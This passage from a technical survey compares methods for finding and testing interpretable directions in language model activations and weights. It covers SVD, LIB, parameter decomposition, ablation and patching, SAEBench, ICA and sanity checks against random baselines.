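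Looking only at the largest singular values may miss important directions. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those expected from random matrices, treating any departure as a sign of learning. The largest values departed from the random pattern, as expected, but so did the smallest. The paper also reports that the singular vectors for both the largest and smallest values overlapped considerably with the principal components of the activations, so a direction with a small singular value may still matter in the data.

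### Inside attention heads

Millidge and Black had little success with QK matrices, perhaps because a head often chooses where to look by grammar or position, which a word list can't show. Two later studies used the model's behaviour on text instead. If r is the activation at the current token and s the activation at an earlier one, the head's attention score (ignoring constants and position) is

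rᵀMs = Σ σₖ (r·uₖ)(vₖ·s)

A term is large only if the current token scores high on uₖ and the earlier token scores high on the matching vₖ, or if both scores are strongly negative.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why an attention head's singular vectors should match features. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and one attention head. The head had to attend to an earlier token when that token contained one chosen feature and the current token contained another. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value pointed along the two chosen features.

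They also proved a more general result for a head that looks for one pair of features. Its u is proportional to C⁻¹a, where a is the feature's write direction and C is the sum of wwᵀ over all features' write directions w. With only the earlier features A, along (1, 0), and B, along (0.6, 0.8), this gives (0.8, −0.6) for A, which is the read direction that ignores B. So a singular vector should match a feature's write direction only if the features are spread evenly over the space. When Franco and colleagues made the spread about as uneven as they estimated it to be in GPT-2, the average cosine between singular vectors and features was still above 0.75.

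The toy model also handled 20 pairs at once, because the features that the head used became orthogonal to the others. A real model can rearrange its features less freely, since many heads and MLP blocks use the same ones. Franco and colleagues mostly studied heads that detect fewer pairs than they have dimensions. When a head had more pairs than dimensions, some features shared a pair of singular vectors.

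Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they tested an indirect prediction. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and the head's singular vectors match those features, a few terms of the sum should account for most of the token's score. They measured this score relative to the average score of the other tokens. They used heads from GPT-2 and Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry".

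In the Pythia heads, one to four terms were usually enough to reach the total, and fewer were needed as training went on. This count can understate how many terms matter, because terms can be negative. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −4, the total is 1, so the first term alone exceeds it even though all four are large. A second measure without this flaw also showed the score becoming concentrated in fewer terms during training. The concentration disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, so a few large singular values can't explain it. The largest contributions often came from some of the smallest singular values.

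Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, searched for the singular directions that GPT-2 Small needs for a task. They decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices and gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the predictions close to the original model's while setting as many masks as possible to zero. In the OV and MLP matrices, they replaced a masked direction's value with its value on a similar prompt with a different answer, so the remaining directions had to carry only what distinguished the two prompts.

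| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| A number greater than the one given | 4.8% | – | – | 0.33 |
| "He" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minimal, which is fair for the pronoun task but hard to accept for the number task. The directions they kept did better than an equal number of directions chosen at random or by singular value, which is further evidence against ranking directions by singular value.

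Ahmad and colleagues also labelled several directions in head 6 of layer 9. The seventh scored about +3.5 on names and −4.4 on words like "went" and "gave". The 28th scored high on names, often higher on the first mention than on later ones. The top direction responded almost only to the first token of the text, so it may be detecting the massive activations that distort PCA. These labels come from prompts for the indirect object task, which contain little besides names, actions and places, so they may not hold on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to be meaningful units.

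### Searching by downstream effect

Weights show what one block can read. To measure a direction's effect through several blocks, researchers can use the Jacobian J, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of a later activation changes with coordinate j of an earlier one. A small step of length ε along a unit vector u changes the later activation by about εJu. The average squared effect of u over many tokens is therefore

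uᵀ E[JᵀJ] u

This has the same form as the variance that PCA maximises, with E[JᵀJ] in place of the covariance matrix, so the best direction is again the top eigenvector.

A direction with a large effect per unit may hardly vary in practice, so the Local Interaction Basis (LIB) combines the two quantities. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Direction | Typical variation | Effect per unit | Variation × effect |
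|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

PCA would rank A first, the Jacobian alone would rank C first, and LIB would rank B first. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, compute it as follows:

1. In each chosen layer, centre and whiten the activations, dropping directions that hardly vary.
2. Working backwards from the output, compute the Jacobian from each layer to the directions already found in the next, on every example.
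3. Stack these Jacobians into one tall matrix and compute its SVD. The v's are the new directions. Drop those with almost no effect and scale the rest by their singular values.

The aim is to find directions that each affect only a few directions in the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues measured these connections with gradients, then removed the weakest to see how many the network needed.

LIB worked on two toy networks, a small transformer that did modular addition (addition that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number) and an image classifier. It found directions more relevant to the computation than principal components, and the researchers could interpret features from the graph of connections. In the image classifier, the connections were also sparser than with PCA.

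Bushnaq and colleagues tested LIB on GPT-2 Small and TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. The connections between LIB's directions were sometimes sparser than those between PCA's but still dense, and the directions were no easier to interpret. They concluded that LIB in its current form doesn't apply to large language models.

LIB can't find more directions than there are dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this limit to test whether models might use an ordinary set of axes that don't line up with the neurons. LIB's failure on language models is what one would expect under superposition, but it doesn't prove superposition, because the best set of directions differs from one example to the next, and stacking the Jacobians was only a guess at a good compromise between them.

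Jacobians describe the effects of very small changes, but a block with a threshold may barely respond to a small change and respond strongly to a large one. Another kind of search adds a vector of fixed length R to the activations at one layer and adjusts its direction to maximise the change several layers later, averaged over tokens and prompts. Each new vector must be orthogonal to the earlier ones. For very small R, this is the same as the Jacobian search. For larger R, it can find directions that matter only past a threshold, so the choice of R affects the result.

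### Splitting the weights into parts

SVD finds at most one direction per dimension in each matrix and requires the directions to be orthogonal, which largely determines the result in advance. Parameter decomposition drops both restrictions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the company Goodfire, applied a version called VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

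VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which the researchers call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ uₖvₖᵀ

This decomposition resembles SVD, but the vectors needn't be orthogonal, and there can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. As in SVD, each subcomponent reads along one vector and writes along another. The researchers split 24 matrices, all except the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these ended up having any effect, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

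The training signal comes from ablation. For each token, a second network predicts how important each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1. Training then scales each subcomponent by a factor between its predicted importance and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can have any factor from 0 to 1. The model's output should remain nearly the same whatever the factors are. Some factors are random, and an adversary chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Penalties push the predicted importances down and discourage subcomponents that many tokens need.

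Testing every combination is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a quantity and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the quantity unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important.

The same rule discourages feature splitting. If VPD split one general subcomponent into ten specialised ones and used only one at a time, random factors would partly switch on the other nine and spoil the output. Braun and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, and the number in use stayed about the same. They compared it with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. Larger transcoders used more latents, and further checks suggested that the extra latents came from splitting existing features rather than finding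 new ones.

The subcomponents rebuild the model well when all are on, but less well when only the important ones are:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training the original needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random factors | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every factor equal to the predicted importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The adversary exposed a bigger weakness. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Between the original and the decomposed model, it was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but the results show that some supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still change the output a lot in certain combinations.

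In the interpretability test, a language model saw several texts that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, and had to pick out the one that didn't. Subcomponents scored about as well as latents from transcoders trained the usual way, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the model's final output. These scores ignore importances below 0.1, and subcomponents scored much worse without that cutoff. The cutoff seems reasonable, since it raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

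VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same loss when each method used its standard training. That advantage disappeared when both methods used the same training objectives, though VPD still did better when the test differed from the training objective.

An important limitation of the intruder test for finding directions is that it counted a subcomponent as active when the second network predicted that the model needed it, not when the activation scored high on its v. Braun and colleagues expect superposition to produce many high scores that have no effect on the output. A subcomponent can therefore have a clear role even if the highest-scoring tokens along v have no clear pattern.

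### Connections between good directions

Even a perfect set of directions doesn't show which features influence which. The obvious measure is the virtual weight, the dot product of one feature's write direction with another's read direction. It gives the first feature's direct effect on the second's score. But when there are many more features than dimensions, some of these dot products will be large by chance. With 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the largest dot product with any given direction is typically about 0.22.

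In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic looked for accidental weights, called interference weights, in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder and computed all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights among its tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits. They then measured each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities on real text. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

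The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the prediction worse. It rarely has much effect because other parts of the model override it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and both are common continuations.

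Large virtual weights are misleading for some features but not for others. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on parts of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those tokens down the list but left some harmful weights near the top.

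The largest weights alone can also be misleading when several paths lead to the same feature. One feature is active mainly on newlines in computer code, but its largest direct inputs come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, which nearly cancels the direct effect. The feature relies on attention to detect code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from activating on them.

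Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of virtual weights while raising the loss by only 0.01, and 85% while raising it by 0.07. But that still leaves about 50 million virtual weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of all weights were helpful on average, but a small fraction provided most of the benefit. The researchers suspect that a better way of ranking the weights won't make this model simple to read, and that progress will require a different set of directions.

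The same problem affects any word list made with the unembedding, including Millidge and Black's, because each token's score is a virtual weight from the direction to that token. A strange token near the top may reflect accidental overlap in a crowded space rather than what the direction represents. One check is whether the token is ever a plausible next token in text where the direction is active. Accidental overlaps should be smaller in GPT-2 Small than in the tiny model, but still large enough to put an irrelevant word on a list of ten.

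## Testing directions by intervention and on benchmarks

A direction can have an accurate label and still play no part in the model's computation. Like a successful probe, it may pick up information that no later block uses, or it may tend to be active alongside a direction that the model uses. For example, if court citations usually appear in formal text, a direction for formality will predict them fairly well, whether or not it helps the model produce them. Explanation scores can't detect either problem, so researchers change the direction's score on a token and check whether the output changes.

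*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims about models using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates observing, intervening and working out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. It argues that researchers often describe observations in language that only an intervention would justify. For example, finding that an activation predicts whether a model will refuse a request doesn't show that the model represents refusal in that activation.

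### Four ways to edit an activation

Let h be an activation, u a direction of length one and m the average score along u over some body of text. Let g be the activation at the matching token of another input. The four common edits are:

| Edit | New activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | h − (h·u)u | Whether the model needs anything along u |
| Mean ablation | h − (h·u − m)u | Whether the model needs the score to vary |
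| Patching from another input | h + (g·u − h·u)u | Whether the score carries a difference between two inputs |
| Adding the direction (steering) | h + αu | Whether pushing the score changes the output |

Zero ablation is the simplest kind, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that zero is not a special value for a model's activations. Suppose a direction's score averages 20 and stays between 18 and 22. Mean ablation changes the score by at most 2, while zero ablation changes it by about 20. If the output then gets much worse, later blocks may be relying on the constant 20 rather than on the variation the label describes. This is a risk in the residual stream because all activations in a layer share a large common component.

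The effect of mean ablation depends on the text used to compute the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean ablation removes only information that varies across that text. If every passage is in English, mean ablation of a direction for "this is English" does almost nothing. A few extreme tokens can also distort the average, so *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) leaves out the first token of each passage when computing m.

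Patching is the most specific of the four edits if the two inputs differ in only one respect. Some researchers instead patch from many randomly chosen inputs and average the effects, which they call resample ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this differs from mean ablation. Suppose a score is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, and a later neuron fires only when the score is above 6. Mean ablation sets the score to 5, so the neuron never fires, but under resample ablation it fires half the time.

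Steering shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the model uses it to tell inputs apart. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that a steering vector may lie along a direction where every input has the same score. The model can't distinguish inputs by such a score, even if changing it has a dramatic effect.

For a latent, the edit has to respect the difference between reading and writing. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, used

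h + (τ − a)d

where a is the latent's current value, d is its write direction and τ is the value they wanted it to have. In the earlier example, a model writes feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8), so the activation is (1.6, 0.8) when both are present. Zero ablation along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which has lost part of B as well as all of A. A latent that measures A correctly has a value of 1, so setting it to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly B.

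A model may use a direction even if ablating it has no effect. The model may also store the same information elsewhere, or later parts of the model may compensate for the ablation, which *The Hydra Effect* calls self-repair.

### Edits that leave the normal range

Later blocks learned to process the activations that text produces, so their response to anything else may be poor evidence of how they normally work. An edited activation can fall outside the normal range even when every number in it comes from a real one. For example, if Monday lies at (1, 0) on the circle of weekdays, Wednesday lies at about (−0.22, 0.97). Replacing Wednesday's first coordinate with Monday's gives (1, 0.97), which is 40% further from the centre than any weekday and represents neither Monday nor Wednesday. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that patching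 single coordinates will eventually produce such points unless the activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

Steering carries the same risk because α can be as large as the researcher likes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures α in multiples of the average difference between two languages, which makes the size of an edit easy to judge, and tries values up to 30. A large edit can also nearly ablate the rest of the activation, because LayerNorm rescales the result before the next block. If the added vector is ten times as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the rescaling shrinks the original activation to about a tenth of its former size.

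One precaution is to repeat the edit with random directions of the same length, as *Steering the Language Axis* does. Another is to measure side effects, as *Written Once, Read Differently* does by checking how an ablation changes the model's predictions on ordinary text and its accuracy on general-knowledge questions. A third is to remove no more than necessary. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated the apostrophe latent in Pythia-70M, they lowered the activation along its direction only until the latent switched off.

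### Swapping names in Pythia-410M

The best-known early use of patching on learned directions is also in their 2023 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They wanted to know how many latents account for one behaviour, indirect object identification, in layer 11 of Pythia-410M. A typical prompt was "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". The counterfactual prompt replaced "Bob" with another name, such as "Vanessa". The experiment had four steps:

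1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt, and save its output and the value c̄ of every latent at each token.
2. Run the model on the original prompt as far as layer 11, and compute the latents' values c.
3. Choose a set of latents, F, and move each of them to its counterfactual value. If fⱼ is the direction of latent j, the new activation at each token is x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ, summed over F.
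4. Run the remaining layers and compute the KL divergence between the result and the saved output.

A divergence of zero would mean that the patched model predicts "Vanessa" exactly as confidently as if it had read her name.

To decide which latents to patch first, the researchers used Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an algorithm that searches for the parts of a model that matter to a given output. They treated each latent's contribution as independent, averaged its effect over 50 examples, and ranked the latents by that average. The set F contained the first k latents in the ranking. They ranked the latents separately for each set of directions they compared, so each set had its own best order.

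Sparse dictionaries reached a given divergence with fewer patches and a smaller total change to the activations than PCA did. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so simply training an autoencoder doesn't explain the result.

However, sparser dictionaries had larger reconstruction errors, and their divergence stopped falling at a higher level. Patching every principal component replaces the whole activation, so the divergence can fall to zero. Patching every latent can't do this, because it leaves the original activation's reconstruction error in place. If e is the error for the original prompt and ē the error for the counterfactual one, the fully patched activation still differs from the counterfactual activation by ē − e.

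This is good evidence that a sparse dictionary can localise a behaviour better than PCA, but weaker evidence about interpretability. The researchers chose the latents by their effect, not by their labels, and the comparison didn't include ICA, the alternative with the best explanation scores. The task's sentences are also very similar to each other, so the same latents may matter less in ordinary text.

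Reconstruction has improved since 2023. Replacing layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's output raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 25 to 40, which is an increase in loss of about 0.47. A year later, the increase with Bloom's SAEs was at most about 0.27, although the models differ.

The 2023 paper also used ablation to trace what activates the latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M that promotes closing parentheses. The researchers took 20 contexts in which this latent's activation was at least half its maximum, ablated each latent in the previous layer in turn, and ranked those latents by how much the target latent's activation fell. They had also tried to find such connections without text, by passing single directions from one layer through the next MLP block, but found nothing meaningful. They suspected that a single direction is too unlike the block's normal input.

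### Three tests from SAEBench

The name-swapping experiment covers one task. Other researchers later used what they already knew about how GPT-2 Small performs that task to build dictionaries for it, then compared SAEs with these dictionaries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) object in *SAEBench* that this approach is hard to extend to new tasks. Their benchmark runs eight automatic tests on any SAE. They applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M. Three of the tests are especially relevant to judging directions.

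**Sparse probing** measures how well a few latents detect a concept, using 35 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising a profession from a biography or a programming language from a piece of code. The benchmark averages each latent over each text, then selects latents and fits a logistic regression in the same way as Kantamneni and colleagues, but with only 1, 2 or 5 latents. The score is the accuracy on new texts. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream, which reached about 65%, but their scores were too close to distinguish SAE designs reliably.

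**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** measures whether removing a concept's latents damages that concept and nothing else. The texts fall into classes, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and each class has its own linear probe. For class i, the benchmark finds the N latents that contribute most to the class's probe, sets them to zero and rebuilds the activations. If Dᵢⱼ is the resulting drop in the accuracy of the probe for class j, then

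TPP = average of Dᵢⱼ where i = j − average of Dᵢⱼ where i ≠ j

If removing the top latents for any class lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 25 percentage points and of every other probe by 3, the score is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22. Karvonen and colleagues chose zero ablation over steering because steering one or two latents can change a model's behaviour even when many others represent the same concept, whereas erasing a concept by ablation requires finding all the latents that represent it.

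TPP acts only on the probes and never runs the rest of the model, so a high score shows that a few latents hold the information a probe uses, but not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that separated true statements from false ones and found that the latents most aligned with the probe's weights were not the ones that most affected the model's answer. Latents aligned only with the probe mainly changed the probe's output. Selecting latents by how active they were, as well as by alignment, found many more that affected the answer, so the mismatch was partly due to the selection method. The study covers a single task, and results might differ on others.

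**RAVEL** (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) measures the model's own output. It tests whether an edit can change one fact about a thing while leaving related facts alone. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The benchmark computes the latents for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that selects which values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. It then puts the rebuilt activation back into the model, which completes prompts about Paris. The cause score measures how often the chosen attribute changes, the isolation score measures how often the others survive, and the final score is their average. The benchmark trains the mask on 7,000 examples about cities and Nobel laureates and computes the scores on 3,000 others.

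An edit that did nothing should score about 0.5, because it would score 0 on cause and nearly 1 on isolation. As an upper reference, Karvonen and colleagues used a version of Distributed Alignment Search with a mask to train directions specifically for this task, and these scored 0.87. A version of the same search also scored highest in *RAVEL* (2024), which introduced the test on Llama 2 7B.

SAEBench also found that as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the latents' labels got better at predicting which passages activate them, but most designs did worse on tests of whether a few latents contain a whole concept. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a concept among narrower latents. A latent for one narrow kind of dentist biography is easier to label than a latent for all dentists, but erasing "dentist" then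 requires removing many such latents. The main exception to the decline was Matryoshka SAEs, which have to learn general latents as well as narrow ones.

The number of active latents caused a similar conflict. Labels were often better when few latents were active, but TPP and RAVEL scores were highest with more than 400 active per token, far too many for a person to read. These results come from Gemma 2 2B. Tests that depend on named concepts gave quite different patterns in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and spelling less clearly.

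### ICA on the same tests

SAEBench originally compared SAEs with PCA but not with ICA. In June 2026, Liu and Han tested their ICA directions with sparse probing and TPP on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. ICA scores can be negative, so they split each direction into two latents, one for positive scores and one for negative scores. ICA centres its scores on the mean, so setting one of these latents to zero is mean ablation whenever the score is on that side.

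In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with large public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. It also beat dictionaries that use activations themselves as directions, which take less compute to build. To test whether ICA benefits simply from having fewer directions to choose from, Liu and Han restricted a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B to its first, most general latents. These smaller dictionaries still did worse than ICA.

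In TPP, ICA did better than the SAEs when the benchmark removed a small or medium number of directions. The SAEs caught up as the number grew and sometimes overtook ICA. Liu and Han explain this by the size of the dictionaries. In GPT-2 Small, ICA has at most 768 directions, or 1,536 sides, while a public SAE may have around 30,000 latents:

| Number removed | Share of ICA's sides | Share of 30,000 latents |
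|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 33% | 1.7% |

When a dictionary is large, each latent tends to hold a small part of a concept, so removing 20 latents may leave most of the concept in place. Taking 20 sides from ICA removes more of it. When the benchmark removes 500, however, ICA loses a third of its sides, many of which must also carry information about the other classes, while the SAE still has more latents that are specific to the class.

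This favours ICA for someone who wants to inspect or edit a handful of directions, since a person can study 20 directions but not 500. However, the evidence for ICA's lead is weaker than it looks. Liu and Han caution against relying on TPP alone, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found TPP unreliable at its standard settings and noisiest when few latents are removed, which is where ICA led. Liu and Han did not run RAVEL, so it is unknown whether ICA's directions can change one fact without disturbing others.

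### When labels and effects disagree

Several studies have directly compared interpretability with causal effect, mostly in models larger than GPT-2 Small. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked whole SAEs for the same model by how interpretable their latents were and by how well they steered, and found a Kendall correlation of about 0.30 between the two rankings. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest when few latents were active and sometimes negative when many were.

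*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored individual latents in Gemma 2 models in two ways, both based on the tokens that a latent promotes through the unembedding. The input score is high if those tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the output score is high if they match what the model writes when the latent is turned up. Latents with high output scores steered far better. Those with high input scores steered rather poorly, even when they seemed relevant to the concept, so reading the text that activates a latent most is a bad way to choose one for steering.

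Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters questions from eight multiple-choice datasets, and looked for latents that were more active when the model answered incorrectly. They discarded latents that seemed to track the prompt's layout, the answer's letter or the topic. They then edited the remaining latents one at a time, setting each latent's activation to zero, setting it to its average or increasing it.

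Editing latents in the question and answer options changed the logit gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer more than editing randomly chosen active latents did. It also corrected more mistakes, but corrections were rare. Rewording the prompt or reordering the answers could change the direction of the effect.

The logits suggest one reason why a latent can predict mistakes without causing them. Ignoring LayerNorm and later blocks, a latent with value a and write direction d changes the gap between the two answers by

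a × d·(u_right − u_wrong)

where the u's are the unembedding vectors of the two answer letters. A latent that is active when the model is unsure will predict mistakes well. But if its write direction is at right angles to the difference between the two vectors, it doesn't directly favour either answer.

A latent can also have a real effect that is too small to notice in the model's behaviour. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports latents whose ablation changed the output in the direction their labels predicted, but each had only a small effect, and the most selective latents were not the most influential. The paper distinguishes these small-effect latents from highly selective latents with no effect and from latents with large effects, which, according to the paper, probably occur mainly where the model stores a piece of information in only one place.

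The outlier coordinates matter to the model's performance but reveal little about the text, so a direction's large effect on performance doesn't establish what the direction represents.

Whether a direction needs both a clear label and a causal effect depends on the claim being made about it. If the direction is only meant to detect a property, for example to sort documents or flag unusual inputs, a label that predicts its scores on new text is enough. Also requiring a causal effect would exclude useful directions and make the result depend on the task chosen, since a latent for French may have no effect in a test about weekdays.

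A stronger claim is that a direction explains how the model arrives at its output. This claim needs both kinds of evidence, and the effect must also fit the direction's label. The apostrophe latent in Pythia-70M meets this standard, since removing it mainly makes a following "s" less likely. For a direction labelled "legal citations", a fair test would be to patch its score from a passage that has just begun a citation into a matched passage that hasn't. If the label is right, court names and volume numbers should become more likely, and the model's other predictions should barely change.

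## Random baselines and repeatability

A direction can score well for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. The passages may be so alike that any ten of them share a theme. A direction that is active on few tokens may be easy to label just because it is sparse. The language model that scores the label may also be good at guessing. A control keeps the text, the sparsity and the scorer the same and replaces something learned with random numbers. If the score barely changes, it wasn't evidence of learned structure. Repeating the search is also a useful check, since a method that finds the model's own features should find roughly the same ones each time.

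### Recovering known features

The most direct test uses artificial activations, because the researcher knows their true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave each of four SAE designs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data.

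When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

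The second result is less surprising given how unevenly the features appeared. Their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 activations to 6 in 100, and the most common 9% of features made up nearly 60% of all appearances. An SAE could explain most of the variance by learning only those features. If TopK missed the rarest 57%, it missed less than 2% of appearances, which would hardly affect the reconstruction but would matter to anyone looking for rare features.

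The failure with equally common features is more worrying, because rare features can't explain it. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test, with correlated features, would only be harder. But their test already has a lot of interference, since twenty active features disturb a reading by about 0.45 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.16 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. TopK's success shows that recovery was possible, but the researchers don't think its advantage carries over to real activations.

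### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations and asked whether an SAE has to learn its directions to score well. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the write directions are random and never change. The SAE still learns its read directions and thresholds.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the write directions start at random and can turn, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
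- In the frozen encoder, the read directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only its thresholds and write directions.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which 160 were active per token. Editing is the RAVEL score:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
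| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in explanation score (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the other two come from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline came close on every test. The frozen decoder's editing score was only slightly above the 0.5 expected from an edit that does nothing. Its directions were also partly informed by the data, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

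It is also too strong to say that the frozen versions "match" trained SAEs. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs did significantly better than the frozen versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equal. In Llama 3 8B, the frozen versions' editing scores were close to those of trained SAEs, but the trained SAEs scored only about 0.53, so there was almost no effect to detect.

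Explanation scores and probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the write directions are frozen, so freezing the encoder is the stricter control for these two tests. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents had an explanation score above 0.7. Probing results were still better than guessing, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

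The soft-frozen decoder is the hardest baseline to interpret, because "near random" leaves more room for learning than it suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction and q is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can write along

0.8r + 0.6q

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but a latent can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of 0.02. A tighter limit leaves less room for the learned part:

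| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest turn | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | – | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

All of these versions started from uniformly random directions, so the frozen decoder's scores differ from those in the previous table. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores change between 0.95 and 0.80, which suggests that the tests don't depend on having the right directions. But letting the directions turn by just 18 degrees raised the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68, so the results also fit the view that a small learned change accounts for much of the performance.

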